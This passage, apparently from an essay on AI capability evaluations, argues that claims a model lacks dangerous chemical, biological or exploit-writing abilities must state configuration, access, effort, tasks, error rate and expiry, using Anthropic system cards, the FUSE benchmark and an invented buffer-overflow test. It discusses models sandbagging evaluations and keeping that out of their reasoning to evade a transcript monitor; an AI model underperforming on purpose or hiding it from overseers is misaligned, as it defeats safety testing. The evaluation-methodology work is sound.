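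According to the commentary *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic previously placed that model below the thresholds that Mythos had not crossed because the two models seemed about equally capable. This is reasonable for a single comparison, but over several releases, modest differences could add up to a large one unless Anthropic occasionally tests a model directly against the thresholds.

A model's weaknesses also don't easily show that it lacks a capability, because a user might be able to compensate for them. Anthropic said Opus 5 was weaker than Fable in biology because it wasted effort checking its own work and misjudged how much a task required. A good harness or an experienced colleague might correct both problems. Opus 5.5's weaknesses would better support the claim that it lacks a capability if Anthropic showed that they persist when someone tries to compensate for them.

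The summary of this finding in the Opus 5.5 system card omits the configuration, testing budget and error rate. Those details determine whether the finding applies to, for instance, a well-funded laboratory that combines the model with its own specialists and software.

A claim that a model lacks a capability also depends on the model having tried. For the older Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic took 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests, including some from partly trained snapshots, and had a model check them for sandbagging or refusals. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.6* objects that this works only if a model that sandbags sometimes says so in its written reasoning. Anthropic thought it unlikely that a model would sandbag and never mention it. The check takes little effort and is worth doing, but it is most likely to miss sandbagging by models careful enough to keep it out of their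 reasoning, which are the models that would matter most.

Anthropic's case for releasing Opus 5.5 rests only partly on the claim that the model lacks a capability. Anthropic accepts that the model can help with known weapons, and it addresses that risk with filters, the same expanded biological safeguards used for Fable 5.1. If the finding that the model lacks the CB-2 capability is wrong, those filters might still stop some of the harm, at least from users who have to go through them.

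### What a bounded claim has to state

Some researchers state the limits of their tests in advance. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares how much 12 commercial models would help a person with harmful chemistry and biology. It assumes an attacker who has general scientific knowledge but no expertise in the field and no laboratory, and who can question a model repeatedly through its commercial interface. It excludes images, attacks through tools, long autonomous tasks, tampering with training, and any harm in the real world.

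FUSE scores each model separately on what it knows, how well it resists persuasion, and how usable its answers are when it complies. It also counts the model's refusals separately from requests that the company's filters silently dropped, a share that reached 78.6% in one case. This keeps a low resistance score or a high refusal rate from being mistaken for a measure of what the model knows.

Jin and colleagues report that their AI judge ranked answers in roughly the same order as three human experts but gave scores 18 to 24 points higher on a 100-point scale. They therefore use the scores only to compare models, not to say how dangerous any one model is.

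The claim that the multiple-choice score is an upper bound on what a model could recall unaided when it writes its own answer goes too far. Results from decoders trained on the unlearned RMU model indicate that a model can hold more knowledge than its multiple-choice score reflects. A commercial interface can also change from one day to the next, so a FUSE profile needs to include the date of testing.

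Barrett and colleagues do include a time limit. Their claim for the robotics company covers three months and ties each approval to the model's version, its scaffolding and its permissions. If any of these changes, the agent loses the right to add code until someone has checked the new combination. (They set the acceptable chance of harm at 1 in 10,000 and admit that they haven't derived that number from anything.)

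These examples suggest six things that a bounded claim should state. The next table lists them for an invented test of the buffer-overflow model.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Version 3 of the model, helpful-only, with filters off, a debugger, and memory of its earlier attempts |
| Access | Text, tools and fine-tuning through the company's interface, without the weights or activations |
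| Effort | Five specialists for 20 business days, 500 worked exploits for training, and 50 million tokens per program |
| Tasks | 100 new programs, each with one buffer overflow; any working exploit within the token limit counts as a success |
| Result and error rate | One success in 100; in a trial run, the same procedure missed the ability in 2 of 20 locked models |
| Expiry | Three months, or sooner if the version, tools or fine-tuning options change, the weights leak, or someone publishes a clearly better harness |

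One success in 100 puts the success rate for programs of this kind below 4.7%, with 95% confidence. The company can therefore claim that, until the end of March, attackers with no more than this access and effort will exploit fewer than one in twenty such overflows with version 3.

The confidence figure accounts only for chance in which programs were sampled. The trial with locked models measures the other risk, that the procedure fails to bring out an ability the model has. The procedure missed the ability in 10% of the locked models, though with only 20 models the true miss rate could be as high as 28%. Someone who initially saw a 20% chance that the model can exploit at least one in twenty programs would then put it at 2.4%, or 6.6% with the higher miss rate. Both figures assume that the locked models are as hard to unlock as a model whose ability is hidden for some other reason.

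The claim doesn't cover an attacker who steals the weights, or one with six specialists or a longer list of exploits. The company may have good reasons to think such attackers would fail too, but the test didn't include these attackers, so it would need to give those reasons separately.
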